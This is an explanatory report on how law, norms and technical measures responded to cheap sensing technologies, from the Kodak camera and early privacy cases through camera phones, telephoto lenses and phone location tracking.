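# How societies have responded to cheap sensing technologies, from the hand camera to AI perception

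## What counts as cheap sensing and the three kinds of response

A way of seeing, hearing or locating people counts as cheap sensing once its cost has fallen so far that many more people can use it. The hand camera made photography cheap in this sense from 1888. Later came the telephoto lens, the wiretap, the radio scanner, the thermal camera, the drone and, most recently, AI that can identify a face or work out where a photograph was taken. Each time, people had to decide how to respond to neighbours, companies and police forces who could suddenly find out more than before. This report covers why their responses differed so much and whether the same reasons will hold for AI.

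Two American cases show the range of responses. Hobbyists with a radio scanner could once listen to strangers' cellular calls, but phones now encrypt the signal, so the scanner picks up only noise. Photographing strangers in the street is still easy and mostly legal, but people hold back out of good manners.

### Three responses

Norms are shared rules about when sensing or publishing is acceptable. People enforce them by disapproval, house rules, professional codes or private lawsuits. One example is the restraint most photographers show on the street.

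Hardening is a physical or technical change to the target, the signal or the device that makes sensing harder to do or easier to notice. Encrypting a call hardens the signal, and drawing a curtain hardens the target. Companies can do this for their customers. For years, American police asked Google for lists of phones that had been near a crime scene. In July 2025, Google moved the underlying location records from its servers to users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that it can no longer answer such requests.

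Under centralized control, a state or licensed body decides who may make, own or use the technology, or keeps that use for itself. American wiretapping law works roughly this way. It bars private people from tapping other people's calls but lets police do so with a judge's order.

Many real measures mix these responses, and we can sort them by asking what would actually stop someone. A right to sue over a photograph is a norm backed by law, even though it involves courts. Nobody needs permission to take the photograph. The person in it has to object afterwards and bring the case, and the court then enforces a view of decent conduct. A light that comes on when a pair of camera glasses is recording counts as hardening of the device, since it makes recording noticeable whatever the wearer's manners are. It is weak hardening, because once people have noticed the light, only disapproval makes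 the wearer stop. A rule that police must ask a judge before using a sensor is centralized control, but only of the police.

Marx and Muschert (2007), in *Personal Information, Borders, and the New Surveillance Studies*, found no commonly held way of classifying surveillance research, so there is no standard scheme to check this one against. Marx had earlier suggested 27 dimensions for comparing means of surveillance. They use "privacy norms" for any rule that information should stay unavailable, including formal law. A narrower sense that leaves out law is more useful for this history, because a custom that people enforce on one another works very differently from a licence that an official can refuse.

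### The state, companies and private people

A warrant is a judge's advance permission for a search, which may be given only on evidence and only for a specified target. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, police normally need a warrant when their observation counts as a search. Under the test from *Katz v. United States* (1967), observation usually counts as a search if it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. This means something that a person tries to keep private and that society accepts as private. Physical intrusion can also count as a search, and Kerr (2025) reports in *The Two Tests of Search Law* that lower courts are unsure how the two tests differ.

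All of this binds the government. It does nothing about a company or a neighbour with the same sensor, so a single technology can meet a different response for each. (The details are American, as is most of the record on cheap sensing.)

Phone location is an example. In 2019 police in Midlothian, Virginia, were looking for a man who had robbed a credit union, and they got a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building. Google supplied unnamed traces for 19 users. Police cut the list to nine and then to three, and Google gave them those three names, including Okello Chatrie's. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that police had carried out a search, because people reasonably expect their phone's location to stay private, even when the records cover only two hours and a company holds them. The justices left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

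Google needed no warrant to log those phones' locations every two minutes or so. More than 500 million users had switched the feature on, after Google repeatedly prompted them to. Companies answer to regulators instead. In June 2026, according to Techdirt's *location data* coverage, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in favour of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, in its effort to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations.

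Data can pass easily from companies to the state, though. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reported in March that the bureau was still buying such data from third parties. *Chatrie*, three months later, concerned records that police had demanded from a company. An agency that needs a warrant to demand a record may still be able to buy it. Neither the warrant rule nor the regulator's fines apply to a private person who hides a tracker in a partner's car. That is left to stalking laws and, where those don't apply, to norms.

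### What it costs to follow someone

"Cheap" means little without a number. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates what US federal agents would pay per hour to follow one suspect's car without the driver noticing. The estimate puts figures to an argument from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police had kept a GPS tracker on a car for 28 days. Five justices thought that tracking for so long violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, and Justice Samuel Alito argued, without giving figures, that the best protection people used to have was practical, because following someone for weeks was so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it.

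The estimates start with the cost of an FBI agent's hour. Pay and benefits of about $130,962 a year, spread over 2,600 working hours, come to roughly $50 an hour. A covert tail through a city takes five cars, one for each direction the suspect might turn and one to move ahead of the team. With one agent in each car, that costs $250 for the agents and $25 for running the cars, or $275 an hour. A GPS tracker takes two agents an hour to fit and another hour to remove, which costs $200, plus a service fee of about $40 a month. Once fitted, it runs by itself. Tracking a phone through its network costs whatever the carrier charges the police, and the estimate for this is based on prices from August 2009.

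| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covert | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone, through T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone, through AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone, through Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

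The most striking ratio compares the cost of five cars with that of a tracker over 28 days, or 672 hours. The five cars together cost $275 an hour, for a total of 672 × $275 = $184,800. The tracker costs $240 for the same period, so the cars are $184,800 ÷ $240 = 770 times as expensive. Bankston and Soltani give the ratio as "nearly 775", a small error that doesn't affect the comparison.

The totals in the table are also correct, but some of the comparisons are less reliable than they look. Phone tracking, which the essay presents as even cheaper than GPS, was cheaper with all three carriers over a single day, but over 28 days only Sprint, with its flat $30 fee, cost less. AT&T cost more than three times as much as GPS over that period, and T-Mobile more than eleven times. The essay also counts two agents in a lone pursuit car but only one in each of the five cars used for a covert tail.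 With two in each, the covert tail costs $525 an hour and the ratio to GPS rises to 1,470. The main finding still stands, since an error of a factor of two hardly matters when the gap is a factor of several hundred.

Labour accounts for nearly all of the gap in cost. The radio beeper of the 1970s and 1980s gave agents the direction of a car from two to four miles away. It cut the team from five agents to two, but those two had to stay on duty throughout the chase, so the cost fell by a factor of only about 2.6. With a GPS tracker, agents don't have to follow the car once they have fitted the device.

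Bankston and Soltani turned this into a rule of thumb for judges: if a new technique costs a tenth or less of the old one, its use violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. They concede that drawing the line at ten is somewhat arbitrary. A tracker costs $240 whether it is used for an afternoon or a month, so by their figures it becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper only after about 21 hours, and the rule would not cover shorter tracking. In *Chatrie*, however, the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that two hours of location data was too little to count. The rule might also miss a technology that got five times cheaper, and then five times cheaper again, if a judge compared it only with the previous generation.

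A tenfold fall in cost still seems a sensible sign that something has become cheap, leaving constitutional law aside. But the figures omit the price of equipment and the time agents spend reviewing what they collect. Omitting equipment is reasonable for the FBI, which can spread the price of a device over many cases. For an amateur, equipment is most of the cost, so the retail price is a better guide for cameras and drones. Omitting review time is a bigger problem, because the measure would miss a technology that made only reviewing cheaper, which is much of what AI does with photographs and recordings.

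Some sensors have no earlier price to compare with. Simmons (2007), in *Why 2007 is Not Like 1984*, distinguishes tools that make traditional surveillance more efficient from tools that do what was previously impossible. A camera that shows heat escaping through the wall of a house, for example, replaces no older method.

### Why cost changes who is watched

If following someone in public costs $184,800 a month, police will do it only when they badly want to catch that person, but at $240 they can do it on a hunch, even if the law hasn't changed. Harry Surden, a law professor whose work Bankston and Soltani draw on, calls the earlier protection a structural right because expense protected people much as a statute would have. A new device can remove that protection without a vote in any legislature.

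By the FBI's own figures, it had about 3,000 GPS trackers in place when the Supreme Court decided *Jones*, and it employed 13,785 agents. Following that many people with teams of five would take 15,000 agents on duty at once. Round-the-clock cover would take about 50,000 agents working the 50-hour week that Bankston and Soltani use to calculate pay. After the ruling, the bureau had to get warrants for its trackers or switch them off, and in many cases it went back to following people with teams of six to eight agents.

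Cheap sensing also changes how police find suspects. Joh (2016) writes that officers have usually found leads by focusing on particular people, and that new technologies both lower the cost of doing so and help police pick out suspicious people in the first place. The Google requests went further because they began with a place and no suspect. In Midlothian, police received traces of 19 people and dropped 16 of those people without learning their names.

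Google received its first such warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Some of that growth probably came from police departments hearing about the technique from one another. It did not come from looser law. If anything, the Supreme Court tightened the rules in 2018, when it held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone carrier's location records. The justices based their reasoning partly on cost, calling phone tracking "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient" in a passage that Inside Privacy quotes.

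A warrant requirement restores some of the effort that cheap sensing removed, though perhaps not much. TeachPrivacy (2026) cites a study in which 98 percent of warrant reviews eventually ended in approval and the median review took three minutes. The approval rate may be high partly because police do not submit weak applications, so it does not prove that warrants are worthless. Still, a three-minute review takes far less effort than a month of surveillance with five cars.

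Simmons thinks the usual story of shrinking privacy is one-sided. In 1950 almost every American home shared its telephone line with up to ten other households, any of which could listen in. Mobile phones and inexpensive encryption have since made private conversation far easier, and Simmons argues that many of the government's invasive new tools only restore abilities that police had lost. This is a fair point about the content of conversations, but it is much weaker for location, because the phone that keeps a call private could also, with Google's location feature switched on, record its owner's position about 720 times a day.

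### When a response has won

A response has won if it still governs ordinary conduct decades later, or if it ended the practice. A statute that nobody follows or enforces has not won, however long it has been law. A norm can win even if a few photographers make a living by ignoring it, as long as most people follow it. A winning response is not necessarily a good one, since bad rules can also last.

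We credit a response with ending a practice only where it plausibly caused the ending. It is easier to see that a practice ended than to say why. Neighbours could no longer listen in once households gave up party lines, but households may have given them up for convenience rather than privacy.

A verdict on a response also has to specify which practice it affected and who was doing the watching. Google was the only company known to comply with these location requests, so its 2025 change looks like a clear success for hardening against that one police technique. It did not stop the FBI from buying location data elsewhere. The change is also so recent that it can count as a success only for ending a practice, since nobody can yet know whether it will last.

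## Hand-held cameras and the norms that formed around them

The hand camera went on sale in 1888, long enough ago to see which responses to it lasted. Before then, most people encountered a camera only in a studio. According to Lake's *Kodak Camera* (2019), portraits made up 95 percent of all photography around 1850. Making one took bulky equipment, expert knowledge and good light. The sitter had to keep still and cooperate, so a photographer could hardly take someone's portrait without their knowledge.

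George Eastman's Kodak removed most of that work. It cost $25 and came loaded with film for 100 pictures. When the film was finished, the owner posted the whole camera to Eastman's factory in Rochester, New York, with another $10, and the factory sent back the prints and the reloaded camera. The Saturday Evening Post's *Vintage Advertising* (2021) puts those prices at $690 and $270 in modern money, so the camera was still a luxury. In 1900 Eastman brought out the Brownie, which cost $1. Its owners could take the film out themselves and have a local shop develop it. The price of a camera had fallen 25-fold in twelve years, well past the tenfold drop that Bankston and Soltani use as their threshold.

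Sales were slow at first. The company sold 2,500 cameras in the first year, according to the Post, and American Heritage puts the number of Kodak owners at 13,000 by 1889. EBSCO's *Kodak Introduces Brownie Cameras* gives a total of 100,000 cameras by the mid-1890s, half of them sold in Europe. The Brownie did much better, selling more than 150,000 in its first year, according to the Digital Public Library of America's *Photography for Everyone*, and nearly 250,000 by the end of 1901, according to EBSCO.

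It is much harder to say how many Americans had a camera by 1905. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight* says that Eastman had sold 1.2 million cameras and persuaded nearly a third of the population to take up photography. In the same magazine, *The Invention of the "Snapshot" Changed the Way We Viewed the World* says that a third of households owned a camera. Both shares are too high for 1.2 million cameras, since the country then had about 84 million people and 18 million households. A third of the population is 28 million people, or 23 for every camera Eastman had sold, and a third of households is 6 million, or five for every camera.

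The Saturday Evening Post reports that Eastman had sold 10 million cameras by 1905. That would be enough to support the household claim, but it is hard to believe when only 250,000 Brownies were sold in the first two years. The low figure is also doubtful, because the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Kodak and the Rise of Amateur Photography* quotes a journal's estimate that amateurs already had 1.5 million roll-film cameras by 1898.

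The household version is more plausible. The other may be a garbled copy of it, because if a third of households owned a camera, about a third of people lived with one. But Eastman's sales of 1.2 million cameras mean that at most one household in fifteen had an Eastman. The share of households with any camera was probably between one in fifteen and one in three.

### Kodak fiends and camera bans

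Hand cameras alarmed people long before they were common. *The Kodak Fiend*, an article in the *Hawaiian Gazette* in December 1890, began, "Have you seen the Kodak fiend? Well, he has seen you." There were only some tens of thousands of Kodaks in the world at the time. The *Hartford Courant* warned that a respectable citizen could no longer misbehave without risking that a photograph would reach his Sunday school class. Newspapers were also among the fiends' best customers, paying twice as much for a picture taken without a famous person's knowledge as for a studio portrait, according to *Smithsonian* magazine.

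Some people used or threatened violence against photographers. Young men in Britain reportedly formed an association to thrash those who photographed women coming out of the sea. In the United States, Reginald Vanderbilt horsewhipped a man he accused of photographing him.

Resorts and public monuments tried banning cameras. In July 1891 James Bradley, founder of the New Jersey seaside town of Asbury Park, forbade Kodaks on the beach and told the police to arrest anyone they caught taking a snapshot. According to the American Journal of Photography's *No Kodaks There*, women had been giving up sea bathing for fear of ending up in a stranger's album, and they welcomed the order. The article suggested that Bradley may also have been trying to placate them after making them wear stockings in the water.

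It is unclear how long his order lasted. The George Eastman Museum holds an *Article regarding Kodak photography being forbidden at beach* from about 1894, so beach bans were still in the news a few years later. The Washington Monument barred Kodaks "for a time", according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Camera fiends*. That ban was probably short, because the museum also has an 1891 newspaper clipping about the Acting Secretary of War permitting Kodaks there. If the permission was general and not a favour to one party, the ban lasted three years at most.

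Camera bans are hard to enforce on a beach because it has no door and a policeman has to see the photographer in the act. Bans have lasted longer where staff control the entrance. The White House banned cameras from its public tours for more than 40 years, until July 2015, though that rule may have had little to do with privacy (White House, 2015).

### Warren and Brandeis look for a right

In *The Right to Privacy*, published in December 1890, the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that courts did not need a new statute to stop people from publishing private pictures.

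Warren and Brandeis first explained why the existing remedies fell short. Libel law protected a person's reputation, so it didn't help someone upset by an accurate photograph that made nobody think worse of her. Contract law was more promising, because in 1888 an English court had stopped a photographer from exhibiting and selling a customer's portrait on the grounds that their agreement implied he would not. During the argument the judge asked what would happen if someone took the picture "on the sly", and the customer's lawyer replied that there would then be no contract to enforce. Warren and Brandeis used this gap to argue that people needed a right that held against everybody. Contract law had been good enough while a portrait required a sitting, but with the new cameras a stranger could take one without agreeing to anything.

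Warren and Brandeis found the basis for a right to privacy in cases about unpublished letters and art. In 1849 an English court forbade a man named Strange to publish etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure, or even a catalogue describing them. Copyright would have covered the copies but not the catalogue, so Warren and Brandeis concluded that the court was protecting the couple's choice to keep the etchings to themselves. They called this principle one of "inviolate personality" and thought it should protect a person's face as well as their art.

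This last step is the weakest, because the royal etchings were private until someone leaked them, whereas anyone in the street can see a passer-by's face. Warren and Brandeis considered a related objection, that the law protected only deliberate creative work, and replied that behaving well at home can take more effort than painting a picture. That may be true, but it does not explain why a person should control an image of something she has already shown to everyone around her.

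Warren and Brandeis's proposal was also more modest than its reputation suggests. It dealt with publishing pictures and private facts, and set no penalty for taking a photograph. It exempted matters of public interest and anything the person had agreed to make public, and it mostly left spoken gossip alone. Publishers could not defend themselves by showing that a story was true or that they had meant no harm. The main remedy was damages. Warren and Brandeis would have liked criminal penalties too, but accepted that only a legislature could create them. The legal scholar William Prosser、in 1960, listed the four torts, or civil wrongs, that Smithsonian magazine credits Warren and Brandeis with inventing, as Jomeen explains in *Street Photography in New York and Paris*.

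### Roberson, the New York statute and Pavesich

Abigail Roberson, a 17-year-old orphan from Rochester, had her portrait taken at a local studio for her own use. Months later she saw her face on a bag of flour at a neighbour's house. The Franklin Mills company had used the portrait in about 25,000 advertisements, under the slogan "Flour of the Family". Smithsonian magazine reports that the advertisements were plastered around her hometown, while *A Teen Girl's Stolen Photo Sparked America's First Battle Over Image Rights* (Gandhi, 2026) reports that they were displayed across the country and abroad. Roberson took to her bed with shock. She then sued the flour company and the firm that had printed the advertisements, seeking $15,000 and a court order to stop them from using her picture.

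She won in the lower court. In 1902 New York's highest court reversed that decision by four votes to three and held that the state's common law, the law judges make through their decisions, contained no right to privacy. The majority feared a flood of lawsuits and a threat to freedom of the press. Chief Judge Alton Parker added that the portrait was a good one and that other women might have taken its use as a compliment. But the court pointed out that the legislature could forbid such advertisements.

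Newspapers attacked the ruling, and the next year the legislature passed the first privacy statute in the United States. The 1903 law made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and it let the person sue for damages and an injunction. When Parker ran for president in 1904, he complained about photographers outside his house. Roberson replied in an open letter in *The New York Times*, reminding him that under his own ruling he had no right to be left alone.

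Georgia reached a similar result through its courts. An insurance company had put a photograph of Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, in a newspaper advertisement, next to a picture of a shabby and sickly man. The text had Pavesich saying he was glad he had bought the company's insurance, while the other man regretted having none. Pavesich had never bought a policy. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905), the Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously held that he could sue for invasion of privacy without proving any financial loss.

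The Georgia court conceded that no decision before 1890 had explicitly recognised such a right. It derived one from natural law and from the liberty protected by the state and federal constitutions. It reasoned that people who are free to show themselves in public must also be free to withdraw. It rejected the majority's reasoning in *Roberson* and adopted that of a dissenting judge. The court also found the advertisement libellous, because people who knew that Pavesich had no policy would have taken him for a liar. He might therefore have won something even without the new right.

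Other states moved towards Georgia's view, and by 1960 most recognised some form of the right. New York's courts still do not, and people there can rely only on the 1903 statute, as Chambers' *Time Exposure* (2026) confirms.

Cheap printing and the growth of advertising did at least as much as the hand camera to produce these lawsuits. Roberson had posed in a studio, and the picture of Pavesich came from a negative that a photographer had kept, so neither case began with a stranger taking snapshots with a Kodak. The cases therefore don't quite fit the story that the Kodak caused a panic and the law then caught up. Neither the New York statute nor the Georgia decision helped the woman photographed by a stranger on the beach, unless the stranger sold her picture to an advertiser.

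### What the law left to manners

New York's courts have kept close to the statute's wording. Two cases that Chambers describes show the limits of what it covers. In the first, someone secretly photographed a mother and her small daughter from behind as they waded naked in a stream on private land, and a company used the picture to advertise a cellulite treatment. In 1984 the state's highest court let the mother's claim go ahead even though neither face was visible, because a jury might find that people could recognise her from her hair and build.

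The second case concerned Erno Nussenzweig, a Hasidic Jew whom the artist Philip-Lorca diCorcia photographed in Times Square without his knowledge. The picture showed Nussenzweig's face clearly, and diCorcia exhibited it in a gallery. Nussenzweig lost in 2007 because he had sued too late. One judge in the lower court also thought the picture was protected expression, even though the gallery sold a catalogue that included it.

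News photographs have even stronger legal protection. In a 1990 case, a couple with six children sued the magazine *Omni* for illustrating an article about caffeine and in vitro fertilisation with a picture of their family. None of the children had been conceived through in vitro fertilisation, but the court dismissed the case because the subject was newsworthy and a picture of a large family had some connection to it.

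A New Yorker who dislikes a stranger's camera therefore has to rely mostly on the stranger's manners. Such manners took time to develop. A 1900 article in the *Ladies' Home Journal*, quoted by Lake, complained that the etiquette of the "kodaker" had not kept up with the Kodak, and that some people still did not understand that others strongly disliked being photographed.

Germany set different limits on photography. Otto von Bismarck, the former chancellor, died at his estate at Friedrichsruh in July 1898. Two photographers bribed their way into the house that night and photographed the body by flashlight. His family sued, and in 1899 Germany's highest court ordered the pictures destroyed. Like the New York judges three years later, the German judges had no general right to one's own image to apply, so they based their ruling on the photographers' illegal entry into the house.

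The German legislature closed this gap in a 1907 law on art and photography, which is still in force. Nobody may distribute or publicly display a person's portrait without that person's consent, whatever the purpose. For ten years after the person's death, the relatives must consent. The law makes exceptions for figures of contemporary history, for crowds, and for people who happen to be in a picture of a place.

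New York allows a person's picture to be published without consent unless it is used for advertising or trade. Germany requires consent unless an exception applies, so a German flour company would have needed Roberson's, and so would a newspaper that wanted her on its front page only because she was pretty. Like New York's law, the German law of 1907 did not make taking the picture an offence. Germany made secret photography inside homes and similar private spaces a crime only in 2004, after camera phones had appeared.

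### Camera phones

J-Phone, a Japanese carrier, began selling a phone with a built-in camera in late 2000. People usually left their cameras at home unless they expected to take pictures, but they took their phones everywhere, including into changing rooms and crowded trains. A person holding a phone did not look like a photographer, and could send a picture to other people within seconds.

A few governments tried to keep camera phones out. Saudi Arabia banned them but gave up at the end of 2004, by which time many people there already owned one. Japan and South Korea allowed the phones but made them audible. Japanese carriers and manufacturers agreed among themselves to sell phones with a shutter sound that users could not switch off. South Korea's telecoms standards body adopted a similar rule in 2004, requiring a sound of at least 60 decibels, about as loud as conversation. Neither country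 passed a law requiring the sound. A US congressman proposed one in 2009, but his bill never came to a vote.

The evidence on whether the shutter sound deters secret photography is poor, and most of it is discouraging. Police figures rose in both Japan and South Korea while the sound was in use. Japanese police made more than 5,000 arrests for secret photography in 2021, nearly three times as many as in 2010. South Korean police recorded about 2,400 hidden-camera offences in 2012 and more than 6,400 in 2017.

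These figures show that the sound didn't solve the problem, but they don't prove that it was useless. Far more people owned smartphones by the end of each period, and victims may have become readier to report offences. The sound may even have raised the numbers by helping victims notice and catch the culprits. Finding out whether it helped would require comparing similar places with and without the rule, and no such comparison seems to exist.

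A mandatory shutter sound may not prevent covert photography, because silent camera apps and phones from abroad are easy to find, and purpose-built hidden cameras make no noise. Meanwhile, ordinary users put up with a loud click every time they photograph a sleeping baby or a page in a library. When South Korea's civil rights commission asked the public about the rule in 2023, about 85 percent of some 3,800 respondents wanted to be able to turn the sound off.

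Criminal law did more, though legislators often had to revise it. Many American states already had laws against peeping, but these were written with bedrooms and bathrooms in mind. In 2014 the highest court in Massachusetts dismissed charges against a man accused of photographing up women's skirts on Boston trolleys, because the statute protected only people who were nude or partly nude and the women were dressed. The legislature passed a new law the next day, and the governor signed it a day later. England and Wales had the same gap in a 2003 voyeurism offence and closed it in 2019, after a campaign by Gina Martin, who had been photographed this way at a concert. Japan left the matter largely to local ordinances until 2023, when it created a national offence of taking sexual pictures without consent.

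American legislators could not go much further. Texas had made it a crime to photograph people anywhere without their consent for sexual gratification. In 2014 the state's highest criminal court struck down that rule in the case of a man accused of photographing children in swimsuits at a water park. The judges thought it restricted too much ordinary photography in public, which the First Amendment protects. Bradley's ban at the Asbury Park beach would probably have met the same objection.

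Gyms and swimming pools restricted phones in changing rooms before most legislatures acted. Many banned phones, or at least their use, within a few years of the first camera phones. These rules work better than the beach bans because the room has a door, the other people in it have good reason to object, and the owner can expel a member. A 2016 case in Los Angeles shows how house rules and the law now support each other. A woman secretly photographed a 70-year-old in a gym's changing room and posted the picture on an app with a mocking caption. Other users were outraged, the gym chain banned her from all its clubs, and a court later sentenced her to community service and probation.

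### Whether people simply got used to it

In one popular reading of this history, people panicked about cameras and then got used to them. The Hawaiian Gazette was already recommending in 1890 that readers get used to cameras, in an article that ended by advising them to "keep cool, stand erect, and wear a kindly face" whether or not anyone was taking their picture.

Much of the evidence suggests that people came to accept the hand camera. Bans on cameras at beaches disappeared, and people learned to enjoy being photographed. They made a game of chasing one another with Kodaks, and brides began to plan their weddings around the photographs. Tourists now appear in the background of one another's holiday pictures without thinking about it.

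But people did not stop objecting to particular abuses as they got used to cameras. In 1888, the year of the first Kodak, the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock had an amateur photographer arrested for selling pictures that joined the heads of real women to other women's naked bodies. Two years later, the New York police fired their own photographer for selling prints of mugshots to the people in them. New York banned the use of portraits in advertising without consent three years after the Brownie came out, and the ban has lasted more than 120 years. Laws against upskirting came when nearly every adult carried a camera. The theory of "privacy panics", in which alarm over a new device fades as it becomes familiar, explains why people came to accept cameras on beaches much better than it explains why they still object to them in changing rooms.

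People accepted that strangers might photograph them in public, while the list of things a photographer may not do kept growing. The laws and court cases are on record, but we know much less about why people accepted being photographed. They may have stopped minding, or most photographers may have learned to hold back, which gave people less to mind. It is hard to tell which, because nobody has counted the photographs that people decided not to take.

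## Telephoto lenses and rules on photographing from a distance

People can object to a photographer only if they notice one. A bather at Asbury Park could glare at the man with the Kodak or call a policeman. A telephoto lens, which magnifies distant subjects, lets the photographer work from too far away to be noticed. Garden walls and stretches of private land also protect people less, because the photographer can often see over them from a distant hill, boat or upstairs window.

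A short calculation shows how much difference the lens makes. For a distant subject,

image height = subject height × focal length ÷ distance

where the focal length is the figure in millimetres marked on the lens. Take a face 24 centimetres high, 100 metres away. An ordinary 50 mm lens forms an image of it 0.12 mm high. On a digital sensor 36 mm wide with 6,000 pixels across, that is 20 pixels, probably too few to recognise a stranger. A 600 mm lens makes the image 1.44 mm high, or 240 pixels, which is plenty. The photographer might as well be standing eight metres away with the ordinary lens. In practice, camera shake and shimmering air blur pictures taken from very far off.

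A professional 600 mm lens costs more than $10,000, so for a long time mostly working photographers owned such lenses. In 2015 Nikon released a camera for about $600 with a built-in zoom equivalent to a 2,000 mm lens.

### Court-ordered distances

The best-known American case about a press photographer concerned Ron Galella, a freelance who came too close to his subjects. He specialized in photographing Jacqueline Onassis, the widow of President Kennedy, and her two children. The Second Circuit's *Galella v. Onassis* (1973) describes him jumping into the path of young John Kennedy's bicycle, taking a power boat uncomfortably near Onassis as she swam, and bribing doormen for news of the family's movements. He took his most famous picture of her from the back seat of a taxi on 7 October 1971, according to Publishers Weekly. The trial judge issued the first restraining order against him the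 next day.

After a six-week trial, the judge ordered Galella to stay 50 yards from Onassis, 75 yards from the children and 100 yards from their home and schools. The appeals court cut the distance to 25 feet for Onassis and 30 feet for the children, and removed the zone around the home. It thought stricter limits would interfere with legitimate news coverage, and it left him free to photograph Onassis in public and sell the pictures. One judge dissented, pointing out that the trial judge had set large distances because Galella had already ignored vaguer orders.

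Neither 25 feet nor 50 yards would have stopped Galella from getting his pictures. Fifty yards is six times 25 feet, so a 300 mm lens at 50 yards gives the same size of image as a 50 mm lens at 25 feet. The courts were protecting Onassis from being chased and startled. Galella didn't keep to the 25 feet. In *Galella v. Onassis* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1982), Onassis and her daughter accused him of four further violations. Publishers Weekly reports that he gave up photographing Onassis, his favourite subject, after the judge threatened him with seven years in jail.

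A New York photographer who keeps his distance faces much less legal risk. Inforrm (2010), a media law blog, describes a 1993 case in which a journalist trespassed to photograph a woman outdoors from far away. The state's highest court held that this was far less serious than Galella's behaviour.

The artist Arne Svenson used a telephoto lens to photograph Martha and Matthew Foster's family inside their glass-walled apartment. He took the pictures from a neighbouring building, without trespassing, and exhibited them. The ABA Journal's *Artist who photographed neighbors with zoom lens isn't liable for privacy invasion* reports that the Fosters sued after he balked at removing both pictures of their small children. They lost in 2015 because New York's 1903 statute covers only advertising and trade, and the judges counted the photographs as art. CDAS's *Appellate Victory for “The Neighbors”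 Photographer against Right of Privacy Claim* reports that the court said the Fosters' complaints were "best addressed to the Legislature".

### France, Britain and the princess of Monaco

The Fosters would have had a much better case under French law. *The Protection of the Image and Privacy in France* explains that French courts had been protecting people's images for decades under the general law of civil wrongs. In July 1970, parliament added a right to respect for private life to the Civil Code. Judges can award damages and, in urgent cases, order seizures before a full trial. The 1970 law also made it a crime to photograph someone in a private place without consent, even if nobody publishes the picture.

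The criminal offence carries up to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine, but prosecutors seldom win convictions. The French government told the Assemblée nationale that there were 50 convictions in 2000 and 22 in 2001. Since the offence also covers recording private conversations, even fewer must have involved photographs. Most people who object to a picture in France sue for damages instead, but they don't always win. Jomeen describes Paris courts dismissing claims against two well-known photographers who had published pictures of strangers in public places as art.

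A 2012 case shows French law working about as well as it can. The magazine *Closer* printed pictures of the Duchess of Cambridge sunbathing topless at a private château in Provence. Photographers had taken them with long lenses from a public road. Within days a court ordered the magazine to hand over the files, but by then magazines and newspapers in Italy and Ireland had also printed the pictures. In 2017 another court fined *Closer*'s editor and the head of its publishing company €45,000 each, the maximum, and awarded the Duchess and her husband €100,000 in damages.

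In Britain, newspaper editors wrote the rules themselves. Their code of practice already discouraged long-lens pictures of people on private property when Diana, Princess of Wales, died in a Paris car crash in August 1997 while photographers were following her car. A stricter rule on lenses would not have helped her, but the editors tightened the code after her death. From January 1998, it was unacceptable under the code to use long lenses to photograph people in private places without their consent. Private places meant any place, publicly owned or not, where a person could reasonably expect privacy.

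The Press Complaints Commission, which applied the code, could make a newspaper print its criticism but could not fine it. It also interpreted "private places" narrowly. It rejected a complaint from the newsreader Anna Ford, who had been photographed with a long lens on a beach in Majorca, because the beach was open to the public. In 2004 the editors removed the reference to long lenses and forbade photographing people in private places without their consent. The present code, applied by a successor body that can impose fines, forbids photographing people without their consent wherever they have a reasonable expectation of privacy, in public or private places. Both versions allow exceptions in the public interest.

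The European Court of Human Rights went further in *von Hannover v. Germany*, also in 2004. Princess Caroline of Monaco had spent years trying to stop German magazines from printing pictures of her shopping, cycling and eating out. One set, taken from several hundred metres away, showed her tripping over at a beach club. The German courts treated her as a figure of contemporary history, one of the exceptions in the 1907 law, and protected her outside her home only when she had withdrawn to a secluded place.

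The European judges found this inadequate. They based their decision on whether the pictures contributed to a debate of general interest, and pictures of a woman with no official duties going about her day did not. But the ruling did not ban such photography. In 2012 Caroline lost a second case over a skiing-holiday picture, because it illustrated an article about how her family was coping with her father's illness.

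### Trespassing with a lens

In 1998, a year after Diana's death, California's legislature tried to extend the law of trespass to photographs taken with long lenses. The Screen Actors Guild supported the law, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Someone who climbs a fence to photograph a family in its garden is trespassing. Under the new section 1708.8 of the Civil Code, someone who took the same picture from outside with a "visual or auditory enhancing device" could also be liable, if they would have had to trespass to get it without the device. The statute's term for this is constructive invasion of privacy. The person in the picture must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the photographer must have behaved in a way that a reasonable person would find offensive.

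The wording soon looked dated, because a drone with an ordinary camera could hover over a garden and take as good a picture as a long lens could from the street. In 2014 legislators replaced the phrase with "any device", and the California Legislature's *AB 856* (2015) added flying into the airspace above someone's land to the definition of physical invasion. The change to "any device" made the trespass comparison less useful, because every photograph requires a device and the condition, read literally, now covers almost any picture taken from outside. Whether a picture is unlawful therefore depends mostly on the requirements of offensiveness and a reasonable expectation of privacy.

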